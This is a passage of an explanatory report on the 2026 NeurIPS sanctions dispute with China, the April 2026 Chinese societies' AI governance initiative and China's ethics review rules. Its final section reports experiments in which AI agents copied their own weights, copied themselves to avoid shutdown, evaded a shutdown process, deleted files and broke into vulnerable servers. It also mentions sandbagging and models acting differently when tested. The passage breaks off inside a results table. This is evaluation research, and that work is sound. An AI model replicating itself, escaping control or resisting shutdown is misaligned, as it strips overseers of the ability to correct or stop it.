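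The second IEEE case, in 2019, was politically more like the NeurIPS dispute than the first, but legally less like it. The Commerce Department had put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. CCF protested then much as it did in 2026. The department soon made clear that peer review was not a controlled service under its export rules, and the restriction ended. Those rules explicitly exempt fundamental research, but they do not govern SDNs.

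In both earlier cases the US government settled the matter by stating what the law allowed. OFAC issued no such statement in 2026, so the narrower NeurIPS rule depends on the foundation's own reading of the law, which could change if enforcement became stricter. Speaking to The Transmitter, Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, asked whether the organisers had requested an exemption from OFAC and, if so, what the answer was. The handbook does not mention such a request.

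### China's weight at the conferences

A boycott by Chinese researchers would have hurt NeurIPS because they write a large share of its papers, though the size of that share depends on what one counts. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) took all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and counted the institutions that authors had registered on OpenReview, the submissions website, but they published no percentage for China. The Wire China, citing the same project, AI World, reports that China overtook the United States that year and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

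Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authorships for China and 9,058 for the United States. An authorship is one author on one paper, so a professor with ten papers counts ten times. According to Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), Carnegie China instead tracked individual NeurIPS 2025 authors and found that 41 per cent of them were working in China a year later and 34 per cent in the United States. Three years earlier the figures had been 27 and 46 per cent.

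*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives a much lower estimate, 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers from mainland institutions, but does not explain its method. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the other counts and is probably wrong. The same article cites a sample by The Economist in which about half the papers had at least one author with a Chinese academic background. That measure includes people who studied in China and now work in California, many of whom would not be accountable to CCF.

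For ICLR, held in April 2026, AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) used the affiliations printed in the papers. These are more reliable than the registrations used for NeurIPS, because a researcher's online profile can be out of date. Chinese institutions had about 40 per cent of the affiliations on posters, the ordinary form of presentation, and 30 per cent on "orals", the talks that the organisers reserve for about 4 per cent of papers. American institutions had about 30 per cent on posters and 40 per cent on orals. SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* reports 5,000 Chinese "papers" and 3,785 American ones, but these figures must count affiliations, of which one paper can have several. If 4,842 Chinese posters were 40 per cent of the total, ICLR would have had some 12,000 posters, far more than it accepts.

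*China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written news summary from PulseAugur, gives a still higher figure, with over half of accepted ICLR papers coming from mainland China and Hong Kong. If that means papers with at least one author there, it is compatible with 40 per cent of affiliations, because a paper with one Chinese and three American institutions counts as a whole paper in the first measure and a quarter in the second.

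| Conference | Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Paper Copilot | Authorships by country | China 12,046, US 9,058 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie China, in Huxiu | Where authors worked a year later | China 41%, US 34% |
| ICLR 2026 | AI World | Affiliations on posters | China about 40%, US about 30% |
| ICLR 2026 | AI World | Affiliations on orals | China about 30%, US about 40% |

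PulseAugur concludes from the ICLR figures that political tension had not deterred Chinese researchers. The figures cannot support this conclusion, because ICLR had chosen its papers before the NeurIPS dispute began.

Reviewing was the other source of leverage. NeurIPS 2025 relied on 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee the reviews for a batch of papers. Nearly all are volunteers. NeurIPS does not publish their nationalities, but it draws reviewers largely from the people who write the papers, so the Chinese share is presumably high. A full boycott would have removed papers as well as reviewers, so the remaining reviewers might have had no more work than before. A partial boycott would have been harder for the organisers, with researchers refusing to review while their co-authors in other countries kept submitting.

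Chinese researchers have less influence over how the conference is run. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* found nobody from a mainland Chinese institution on the foundation's 2025 board, whose members came mostly from the United States and allied countries. The 2026 organising committee for the yearly meeting does include a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from the Chinese company Ant Group, but the foundation and its lawyers wrote the sanctions clause.

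### After the apology

CAST did not accept the correction as sufficient. The Wire China reported in mid-April that CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers and that Chinese scholars were debating whether to submit before the May deadline. One scholar said the decision was difficult because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different constraints. A former area chair said many of his peers had decided against submitting because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Both spoke anonymously, and two accounts are too few to establish how common such decisions were.

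The same former area chair said the dispute had also led CAST and other national bodies to approach the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu that researchers could not always tie their fate to rules made by others. Scientific ties were already loosening before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications and found that joint Chinese and American work on AI peaked in 2019.

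As of 5 December 2026, there were no public reports that CAST or CCF had withdrawn its measures. CCF's position is less clear than CAST's. CCF had threatened to delist NeurIPS unless the conference corrected its mistake, which NeurIPS says it has done. But CCF had also demanded equal rights for all institutions, and those on the SDN list remain excluded.

CCF downgraded another conference, the older general AI meeting IJCAI, from its A category to B. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60 per cent of all submissions, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* on the technology site Leiphone. Leiphone inferred that CCF's grades matter less to authors than people assume. The case is only loosely comparable to the NeurIPS dispute, because a lower grade is milder than a call for a boycott, and some authors may have submitted before they knew of the downgrade. Many of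 the Chinese authors missed the meeting in Germany because they were refused visas, not because any society in Beijing had asked them to stay away.

NeurIPS 2026 runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December, according to the organisers' October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026). Nobody has published the Chinese share of its accepted papers, so the boycott's effect cannot yet be measured. AI World released its 2025 count during the conference week, and a comparable figure for 2026 may follow soon.

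One sign of continued ties is an invited talk that Tie-Yan Liu, the founding head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, will give in Sydney on 8 December. He is the first invited speaker at the main conference to be working at a university or research institute in mainland China, according to a Leiphone article on the portal NetEase, *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). Earlier speakers with Chinese backgrounds had worked for American universities or for Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The invitation shows that the organisers wanted a prominent mainland speaker and that he was willing to come, but not how many of his colleagues stayed at home.

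### From the boycott to the initiative

The sixteen organisations issued their initiative seventeen days after CAST's measures and the NeurIPS apology. The state news agency Xinhua mentioned the dispute in its report on the initiative, so it expected readers to connect the two. The initiative objects to "academic barriers" but names no conference or country. The overlap between the organisations involved is firmer evidence of a link. CAST, which imposed the funding ban, also convened the drafters, and CCF and probably two other signatories had called for the boycott.

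These facts make it likely that the dispute influenced the initiative's timing and its attention to academic exchange, but they do not show that it caused the initiative. CAST has not disclosed when drafting began, and most of the text restates positions the government had held since 2023. The dispute added a recent grievance, widely known among Chinese computer scientists, in a field where the societies could speak for their own members.

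The boycott also left CAST calling for open exchange while penalising attendance at a leading international conference. CAST's defence rests on the wording of its March statement, which offers the money to foreign conferences that uphold "openness and cooperation". On that view, the boycott enforced openness. It was also one more obstacle to publishing abroad for young researchers in China whose best papers were ready in May.

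## What the text of 13 April 2026 says

The initiative is about 1,500 Chinese characters long and has a preamble, five short parts with headings, and a closing paragraph. CAST's release includes an official English version below the Chinese. Where the two differ, the Chinese is more reliable, because the translators added some words and weakened others.

The preamble is mostly about China. After two sentences on the opportunities and challenges of AI, the drafters commend the Chinese government's approach and its 2023 initiative. They mention no other country's work on AI governance, and no summit or UN resolution, so a foreign society that endorsed the text would also be endorsing the Chinese government's record. The drafters did expect foreign readers. They wrote "China" where the same sentence in CAST's introduction to the release has "our country" (我国).

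The drafters say who should act only in the preamble and the close, where they name scientific societies. Most sentences in between have no subject, as is common in Chinese official prose, and the translators added "we". The drafters refer throughout to academic research, exchange and publishing, so most of the requests apply to researchers, their institutions and their journals.

Much of the content comes from the government. The table compares the initiative with two of the texts China submitted to the UN commission in 2025.

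| Subject | 2023 government initiative | 2025 Action Plan | Initiative of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should keep AI under human control | "Safety and controllability" as a general principle | Development of the technology should stay within what humans can control |
| Exclusive groups | Opposes them, along with barriers made through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Asks only for fewer technology barriers | Opposes "small circles", technological hegemony, academic barriers and unreasonable monopolies |
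| Developing countries | More representation, and help from other countries | Joint laboratories, training and datasets | Joint research, joint training and shared platforms |
| UN body | Supports discussing one | Supports a scientific panel and a dialogue instead | Asks to advance the process of establishing one |
| Ethics | A system of ethics review and regulation | Technical standards on ethics | Routine, standardised ethics review of research |
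| Traceability | For AI technologies | For AI services | For research publishing |
| Loss of control, self-replication, autonomous escape | Not named | Not named | Named as potential systemic risks |
| Academic publishing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stricter checks and more open sharing |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Benefit to people

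In the first part, the societies ask researchers to take human wellbeing as their guiding principle, respect differences in history, culture and social system, and direct AI towards global development problems. Almost all of this comes from the 2023 government initiative, but the societies give no examples of such problems, whereas the government cited climate change and biodiversity.

On the practical side, the societies ask for applied research and for "replicable cases" in which technology has helped the public. A society could comply by finding a county hospital where a diagnostic program had worked well and publishing enough about the data, cost and staff training for another hospital to copy it. The societies do not say who should judge whether a case is beneficial or how many cases they want, so it would be hard for any researcher to violate this part.

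### Security and risk

The second part, which is more demanding, opens by making security or safety (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both) the minimum condition for AI research and governance.

The official English of both the government's 2023 initiative and the societies' text is "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the Chinese differs. The government wrote that AI should always be under human control (处于人类控制之下), while the societies wrote that "the development of the technology" should always stay within the range that humans can control (人类可控范围).

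Read strictly, the newer wording could rule out building a system that people would be unable to control, even if no one had yet lost control of any system. It is also looser in one respect, because people might not be controlling a system that they could control. The change may be only stylistic, since a sentence in the first part is built the same way. Neither text gives a test of control, and only the government's sentence assigns responsibility for it, to the organisations developing AI.

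The societies then name two groups of risks. The existing risks are abuse of algorithms, disinformation, leaks of private data and manipulation of models. The "potential systemic risks" are loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system; self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself without human help; and autonomous escape, in which a system leaves its intended computing environment by its own action.

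None of the three systemic risks appears in the 2023 government initiative, the Shanghai Declaration or the 2025 Action Plan. Naming them is the clearest addition to the government's international position, though the subject was not new in China. In February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a think tank under the industry ministry added loss of control and deception to its safety tests for AI models.

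The text is less clear about what researchers should do about these risks. The societies ask for joint research on safety governance and want to "explore" systems for assessing risks, monitoring them, giving early warning and responding together. An early-warning system would need laboratories to report dangerous results, but the societies do not say who should receive the reports. The requests about data are easier to check, because a laboratory can show that it obtained its data lawfully and respected copyright and people's rights over their personal information.

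The societies also ask institutions to set up ethics review that covers a research project from start to finish, and to make the process standard and routine. In 2023, China's government called for a national system of ethics review. By April 2026, the law already required much of what the societies asked for.

### China's rules on ethics review

Chinese institutions review their own research first, and the authorities bring in outside experts for a short list of projects. The general rules are the trial measures on science and technology ethics review. Ten bodies, including CAST and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, issued them in 2023, and they came into force on 1 December that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides a translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

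Under the 2023 measures, a project needs review if it uses people as research subjects, which includes using their personal data, or if it uses laboratory animals. Other projects need review if they may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for their own reviews. Those working in fields such as AI or medicine must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must include specialists in the field, people with backgrounds in ethics and law, members of different genders and members from outside the institution.

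A second set of measures, for AI alone, followed in 2026. The industry ministry and other agencies opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and issued the trial version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The ministry made it public about two weeks later, so some accounts date the measures to 2 or 3 April, but the Chinese text is dated 20 March and says the measures take effect on the day of issue. CAST is again among the ten issuing bodies, which SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* lists. CAST therefore helped issue binding rules on the ethics review of AI weeks before its societies called for such review.

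The AI measures are in force on a trial basis, and the institutions they depend on are incomplete. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the ministry started a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces that already host national zones for testing AI in industry. The tasks include writing provincial review rules, helping institutions set up committees, and exploring service centres that can review projects for institutions without a suitable committee.

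The AI measures apply to research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Including public order makes their scope of ethics broader than that of most university review boards outside China. CSET's summary of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the aim as protecting both human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order".

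Committees have to consider six subjects: human wellbeing, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, traceable responsibility, and privacy. They assess control by asking whether the system can cope with extreme conditions, whether users can guide it and intervene, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. They assess fairness by looking at how the developers chose the training data and whether they have guarded against bias. The list does not mention whether a model can copy itself or leave its computing environment. A committee could raise these questions when it assesses control, but the measures do not require it to.

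Outside experts must look again at three kinds of project, according to the annex translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

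All three were already on the 2023 list of seven, whose other entries concern biology and brain implants. A large exemption lets an institution skip the second review if the project already needs registration or approval under the rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and that process covers ethics. Geopolitechs says companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, but no article of the measures requires this.

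The AI measures contain no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Article 34 allows scientific societies to write detailed review guidelines for their own fields. CCF, for instance, could act on the initiative's call for standardised review by drafting a guideline for research on AI agents.

### One project under review

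Suppose a laboratory at a provincial university wants to build a companion program for older people who live alone. The program would talk with them every day, remember what they said and adapt its tone to their mood. The laboratory plans to test it on two hundred volunteers.

The project needs review because it involves people, uses their personal data and may affect their health. The project head applies to the university's ethics committee. The application covers the funding, the algorithms, the sources of data, the planned tests and the intended users. It must also include an assessment of the ethical risks, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules. The assessment here would have to cover emotional dependence, which Xinhua's report on the pilot programme mentions as a growing problem.

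The committee may use a simplified procedure, with only two reviewers, if the risks are no greater than those of everyday life. A program that forms an attachment with lonely people is unlikely to qualify, so it would need a full committee meeting. At least five members must attend, with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee itself must have at least seven members under the 2023 measures. SESEC gives this minimum as five, which is the number needed for a meeting.

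The committee must decide within 30 days of accepting the application, although it can extend the period in complex cases. Two thirds of the members present must agree. If they want the program to alert a nurse when a user mentions self-harm, for example, they can order changes and a second review. The Chinese term for this outcome (修改后再审) means that the project has to come back to the committee, though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification". If the laboratory disagrees with the decision, it has three working days to appeal, and a well-founded appeal leads to a new decision within seven.

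The committee must also decide whether the project is on the list of those that outside experts must review. The companion affects emotions, but the measures do not define a system that "joins humans and machines" (人机融合系统). The phrase could be read narrowly, to cover only devices attached to the body, or broadly, to include a program with which somebody forms a close relationship. A cautious committee would probably choose the broad reading, since starting a listed project without that review is a violation.

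If so, the university applies to the provincial authority (or, if a central ministry runs it, to that ministry). The authority appoints at least five experts, none of them from the university's committee, and normally replies within another 30 days. The experts examine whether the first review was lawful and reasonable, and two thirds of them must agree. Under the 2023 measures, they also consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. The university's committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报.

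With no delays, the two stages could take about two months. The university then has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, and the committee checks it at least every six months, rather than every twelve months as it would for an unlisted project. If the laboratory later put the companion into a robot that could lift people out of bed, the risks would change greatly, and both the review and the outside check would start again.

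A public launch would be subject to further rules. In April 2026, five government departments issued interim measures on services that imitate human interaction, in force from 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes ethics review as the foundation of these rules and of those for virtual characters and humanoid robots.

### Fairness between countries

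The third part contains the political complaints. The government had claimed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. The societies instead claim an equal right to take part in AI research and governance, which suits a scientific association better.

The societies also ask for respect for each country's AI policies. Jiang (2026), in *New initiative advocates for global AI governance*, reports this as respect for the right to make such policies, which is a weaker request than the one in the Chinese text. One can accept a country's right to make a policy and still criticise the policy, but respect for the policies themselves leaves less room for criticism, whether of Chinese censorship or of American controls on AI exports.

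The societies then oppose technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable technological monopolies. "Small circles" is a more colloquial version of the government's "exclusive groups". "Academic barriers" is new and fits the NeurIPS dispute. Surprisingly, the societies left out the government's objection to "unilateral coercive measures", although US sanctions law had caused that dispute. By opposing only "unreasonable" monopolies, they also leave room for reasonable ones, such as a temporary patent.

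The societies want developing countries and vulnerable groups to have more influence over access to data, the training of specialists and rule-making. They propose joint research and training, and shared platforms. A university could comply by supervising doctoral students together with a university in Kenya, or by giving researchers there time on its computers. A conference could reserve places on its programme committee for researchers from developing countries. But the societies make no numerical commitments, such as a number of students, projects or hours of computing time.

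### Exchange, standards and the UN body

In the fourth part, the societies want scientists to work across disciplines and borders and to look for common ground with universities, government departments and international organisations. The Chinese phrase for common ground, 最大公约数, literally means "greatest common divisor", and Chinese officials use it for the most that all sides can agree on.

In one sentence, the societies commit to basing AI governance on "scientific research and factual evidence". The three main government texts called for risk assessment and "scientific" standards but contained no such general commitment. Other scientists can hold the societies to this commitment, for instance by asking what evidence they have for the systemic risks they name.

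In the official English, the request for mutual recognition applies only to standards, but the Chinese can also mean that countries should recognise one another's ethical norms (伦理规范和标准互认). Under the 2023 review measures, an international project that needs ethics review must pass the reviews prescribed in every partner's country. The 2026 AI measures allow institutions working together to accept one another's review results, but do not mention foreign reviews or lift the earlier requirement. Full recognition would let a Chinese and a Brazilian laboratory rely on one review, but both governments would have to change their rules.

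The most important change from the government's position concerns the UN. In 2023 the government wrote in Chinese that it actively supported "discussing the establishment" (讨论成立) of an international body to govern AI. In 2026 the societies asked to "advance the process" (推进……进程) of establishing such a body. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version of the 2023 text reads "We support discussions" and omits "actively".

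The wording therefore changed from discussing a body to working towards one. The phrase "within the United Nations framework" also moved. In the 2023 Chinese text it describes where the discussions should take place, and in the 2026 text, where the body should be established. A government could have satisfied the first version by holding talks at the UN and then founding an organisation elsewhere. The second version suggests a body inside the UN system, or at least linked to it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes WAICO, China's own proposed organisation, as running alongside the UN's work on AI and not within it, so WAICO would not obviously qualify.

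The change is limited, because a process can consist only of discussions and the societies describe no powers, members or timetable for the body. A text by scientific societies also cannot change China's position at the UN. The government had dropped the request for a governing body from its 2025 Action Plan, and the societies revived it in firmer language. Jiang makes the language even firmer by leaving out "process" and reporting support for "advancing the establishment" of a body.

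### Public communication and academic publishing

The fifth part begins with popularising science, one of CAST's oldest tasks. The societies want to guide the public towards a correct understanding of how far AI has developed and what its risks are, and to answer people's concerns. They mention dialogue with the public but don't offer people a role in decisions. The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 went further by promising consultations and surveys to involve the public in decisions about AI.

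The passage on publishing and the named systemic risks are the most original parts of the initiative. The societies ask for better checks on academic publications, stricter control of publishing ethics, and more open sharing of results. They want a system with clear responsibilities that people can review, monitor, trace and trust. The drafters took the four Chinese adjectives (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖) directly from the 2023 government initiative, which used them to describe AI technology, and applied them to scientific papers.

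Editors could act on this part without waiting for any government. A journal could ask for proof of ethics approval with every paper that needs it, record who checked the data, and publish corrections beside the original article. It could require authors to release their code unless they stated a reason not to. But the Chinese word for the checks, 审核, means vetting in general, so it could cover checks for state secrets or politically sensitive content as well as peer review.

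The initiative also mentions the "profound changes" that AI is bringing to research itself. On this subject, it calls only for more discussion of research ethics, integrity and scientific culture. It sets no rule on whether authors may use AI to write papers or reviewers may use it to assess them.

### What the English version changes

The official title refers to a "Global Science and Technology Society", which does not exist, and this has misled at least one publication. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that the call "gave rise to" an organisation of that name. The body of the English text makes the mistake easier because the translators put the Chinese term for scientific societies in the singular, as in the preamble's statement that "the science and technology society shoulders the vital mission" of building consensus.

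Other changes are smaller, but several affect how firm or generous the text sounds:

| Chinese | Closer translation | Official English | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 反对 | oppose | strictly oppose | Sounds angrier |
| 合理共享 | reasonable sharing | equitable sharing | Promises more to poorer countries |
| 在……前提下 | on condition of | while | Weakens the limits on open publication |
| 底线要求 | minimum requirement | baseline requirement | Can suggest a starting point instead of a limit |
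| 常态化 | making routine | normalization | Obscures a practical request |

The word "strictly" spread most widely because Xinhua quoted that sentence in its English report. Jiang's China Daily report has "opposes" without "strictly", along with "reasonable sharing" and "safety", so Jiang probably worked from the Chinese. The translators may have added "strictly" to turn a Chinese clause with no subject into an English sentence. Whatever the reason, the word is not good evidence that the societies were taking a harder line than the government.

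### What the societies left out

The initiative has no budget, no secretariat and no date for a further meeting. It also has no procedure for societies outside China to sign it, although its stated aim is a global academic consensus.

The text also contains no capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability at which a developer must add protections or stop. A threshold for self-replication, for example, might be reached when a model copies itself to a second computer in a controlled test. Without one, two laboratories could both accept the text's warning about self-replication but disagree about whether a particular model had reached the danger point.

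The text does not mention companies, even in its list of parties with whom societies should cooperate. The 2023 government initiative welcomed companies' participation, and China's ethics measures bind them directly. The societies have no authority over companies, which may explain the omission. But many of the societies' members work for companies, and the societies could have written a professional code for those engineers that included, for example, a duty to report dangerous test results.

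The societies also leave out the government's call to release AI technology under open-source terms, its paragraph on bias and discrimination, and its demand that suppliers obey the laws of the countries they sell to. They omit military AI as well, even though the Chinese Institute of Command and Control was one of the sixteen signatories.

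## The evidence on loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape

The societies committed to basing AI governance on factual evidence, but they cited no studies for the three "potential systemic risks" they named. Such studies existed by April 2026, and some of the best known came from China.

Loss of control is broader than self-replication or autonomous escape, and it comes in degrees. A company may fail to notice what its system is doing for a few weeks and then shut it down, or people may lose the ability to shut it down at all. Nobody can safely stage the second case, so researchers test whether a system has the abilities it would need to evade control and whether it obeys an order to stop.

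Self-replication is easier to test. Researchers tell a system to copy itself, or give it a job in which a copy would help, then check whether the copy runs and answers messages without the original. A complete copy includes the model's weights (the large file of numbers that training produces) and the agent software that lets the model run commands on a computer.

Researchers test for autonomous escape by putting a system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and recording whether it reaches anything outside. "Autonomous escape" can mean that a model reaches the internet while still running on its developer's machines, where the developer can switch it off. It can also mean that a model moves its weights to machines the developer does not control, in which case switching off the original no longer helps. The societies did not distinguish between the two.

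### How the risks entered Chinese discussion

Chinese scientists had discussed these risks with foreign colleagues for two years before the initiative. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers from China and the West, produced a statement in Beijing on "red lines" for AI. The signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people had explicitly approved this and were taking part. The rule covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A year later Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, quoted it to explain why their experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai mattered.

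In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentioned AI that might copy itself and try to take control from people. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version, Framework 2.0 of September 2025, showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The framework is not a law, but Sheehan and Singer describe it as a roadmap for standards, so it influences the technical rules that Chinese developers will later have to meet.

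In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework for the most capable models, written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework has two thresholds for each type of risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further. The laboratory's first round of tests found no model over a red line (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication, but some "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, crossed it. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since written a framework for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier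 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Chinese institutions were paying more attention to self-replication when the societies raised the risk, but two American companies with some of the strongest models had stopped treating it as a reason to hold a model back. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

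### The Fudan experiments

Before December 2024, developers had mostly tested the separate skills that self-replication requires. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models could do only a few of these tasks. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a study from Fudan University, tested the whole process. It used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, because a copy of a closed model such as OpenAI's would still depend on the company's server.

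The researchers put each model into agent software that let it plan and run commands, and told it to replicate itself on the local device. They gave no further instructions and did not step in. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Neither model ever refused. In three trials, Llama did not identify what a working copy required. In one failed run, a system shut down the program that ran its own model after mistaking that program for an obstacle.

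With only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent for Llama and from 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen, by the usual statistical formula. The trials show that both systems could do the task, but there were too few to rank the two.

The second study, in March 2025, covered 32 models from Chinese, American and European developers and one developer in the United Arab Emirates, again with ten trials each. This time the agent had to log in to a service, obtain a second computing environment and build the copy there. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best, a Mistral model and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. Models with greater general ability tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69). A Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers stored in the weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, also succeeded.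 The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 10 per cent for a model of that size, but its results section gives 30 per cent.

The main weakness of these experiments, as Air and colleagues pointed out, is that the agent already had access to the target. In the first study, the copy ran on the same machine as the original. In the second, the researchers included the login details in the task, and a fresh environment was available on request. The scripts for starting the model were in the agent's folder, though the researchers had left some items off the list of required software to make the task harder. Nobody monitored the target or tried to stop the agent. A junior system administrator could do the same job, and the weights were already free to download.

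The Fudan researchers had a partial answer. To study the worst case, they had defined self-replication from the start as a model copying itself to a device "which it has access to". They also argued that the companies had underestimated their models by testing them with weaker agent software. The companies had not published the details of that software, while Fudan had published its own. In further tests, Qwen2.5 72B also managed to copy itself to machines with missing software, occupied network ports or too little disk space, in some cases by deleting existing files. These were single successes with one model, and the machines were still undefended.

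Whether AI had "surpassed" the red line, as the first paper's title claims, depends on where one draws the line. Fudan counted any working copy made without human help as crossing it. Seven months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used a stricter threshold and found that no model crossed its red line.

Both Fudan papers also describe cases in which a system copied itself to avoid being shut down, but these are much weaker evidence about what AI systems are inclined to do. In the 2024 case, the researchers had inserted code that ordered the system to replicate when someone tried to stop it. The 2025 case came closer to spontaneous behaviour. The researchers asked a system to read an upgrade notice saying that the old version would shut down permanently, and to keep itself and its current work running. It copied itself to another server. Nobody had told it to replicate, but it had been told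 to keep running, and the notice mentioned self-replication. The researchers do not report how often they tried this.

### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks covering four stages of self-replication: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. In 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the institute scored each skill separately and never asked a model to complete all the stages in order.

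The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives later results. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. They did best at the early stages, such as buying computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

This seems to contradict the Fudan result, in which weaker models had installed working copies of themselves months earlier. Different conditions probably explain the discrepancy. Fudan's agents had access to their own files and a machine ready to receive them, and a copy had to run only long enough to answer a greeting. Both results can be true, and together they suggest that replication is hard mainly when nobody has set up the environment for it.

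The institute warned that even a perfect score would not mean a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to do so without instructions. The institute had seen no spontaneous attempts. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test and so scores below its real ability. It found no cases, though a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

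### Newer tests, from Shanghai and Berkeley

Two months before the initiative, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published new results on self-replication in an updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put each agent in charge of an online service and told it to keep the service available while a process repeatedly shut down instances of the service. They did not tell the agents to copy themselves. An agent could keep adding instances to the old group, where the process would remove them again, or create a separate group that the process did not affect. The laboratory called the second solution an "escape".

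Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new instance, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. Some agents started far more instances than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 80 per cent of runs, although it escaped in only 20 per cent.

This design is better evidence of inclination than Fudan's main trials, because the agents came up with copying on their own. But copying was also a sensible solution. A human engineer with the same instructions would probably have set up a new group of servers too, and the laboratory scored the escape as completing the task. Claude and GPT-4o run on their developers' servers, so the new instances cannot have contained the models' weights, which the laboratory's own definition of self-replication requires. The models in this part of the report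 were also old by February 2026, and the laboratory used newer ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in its other tests.

On 7 May 2026, just over three weeks after the initiative, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the experiment that best answers the objection to the Fudan work. Air and colleagues gave each agent the address of a server with a known type of security flaw. The agent had to break in, find login details, transfer a model with its agent software and start the copy. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

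| Model | Runs | Working copies | Share of all runs | Share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 14% | 16% |
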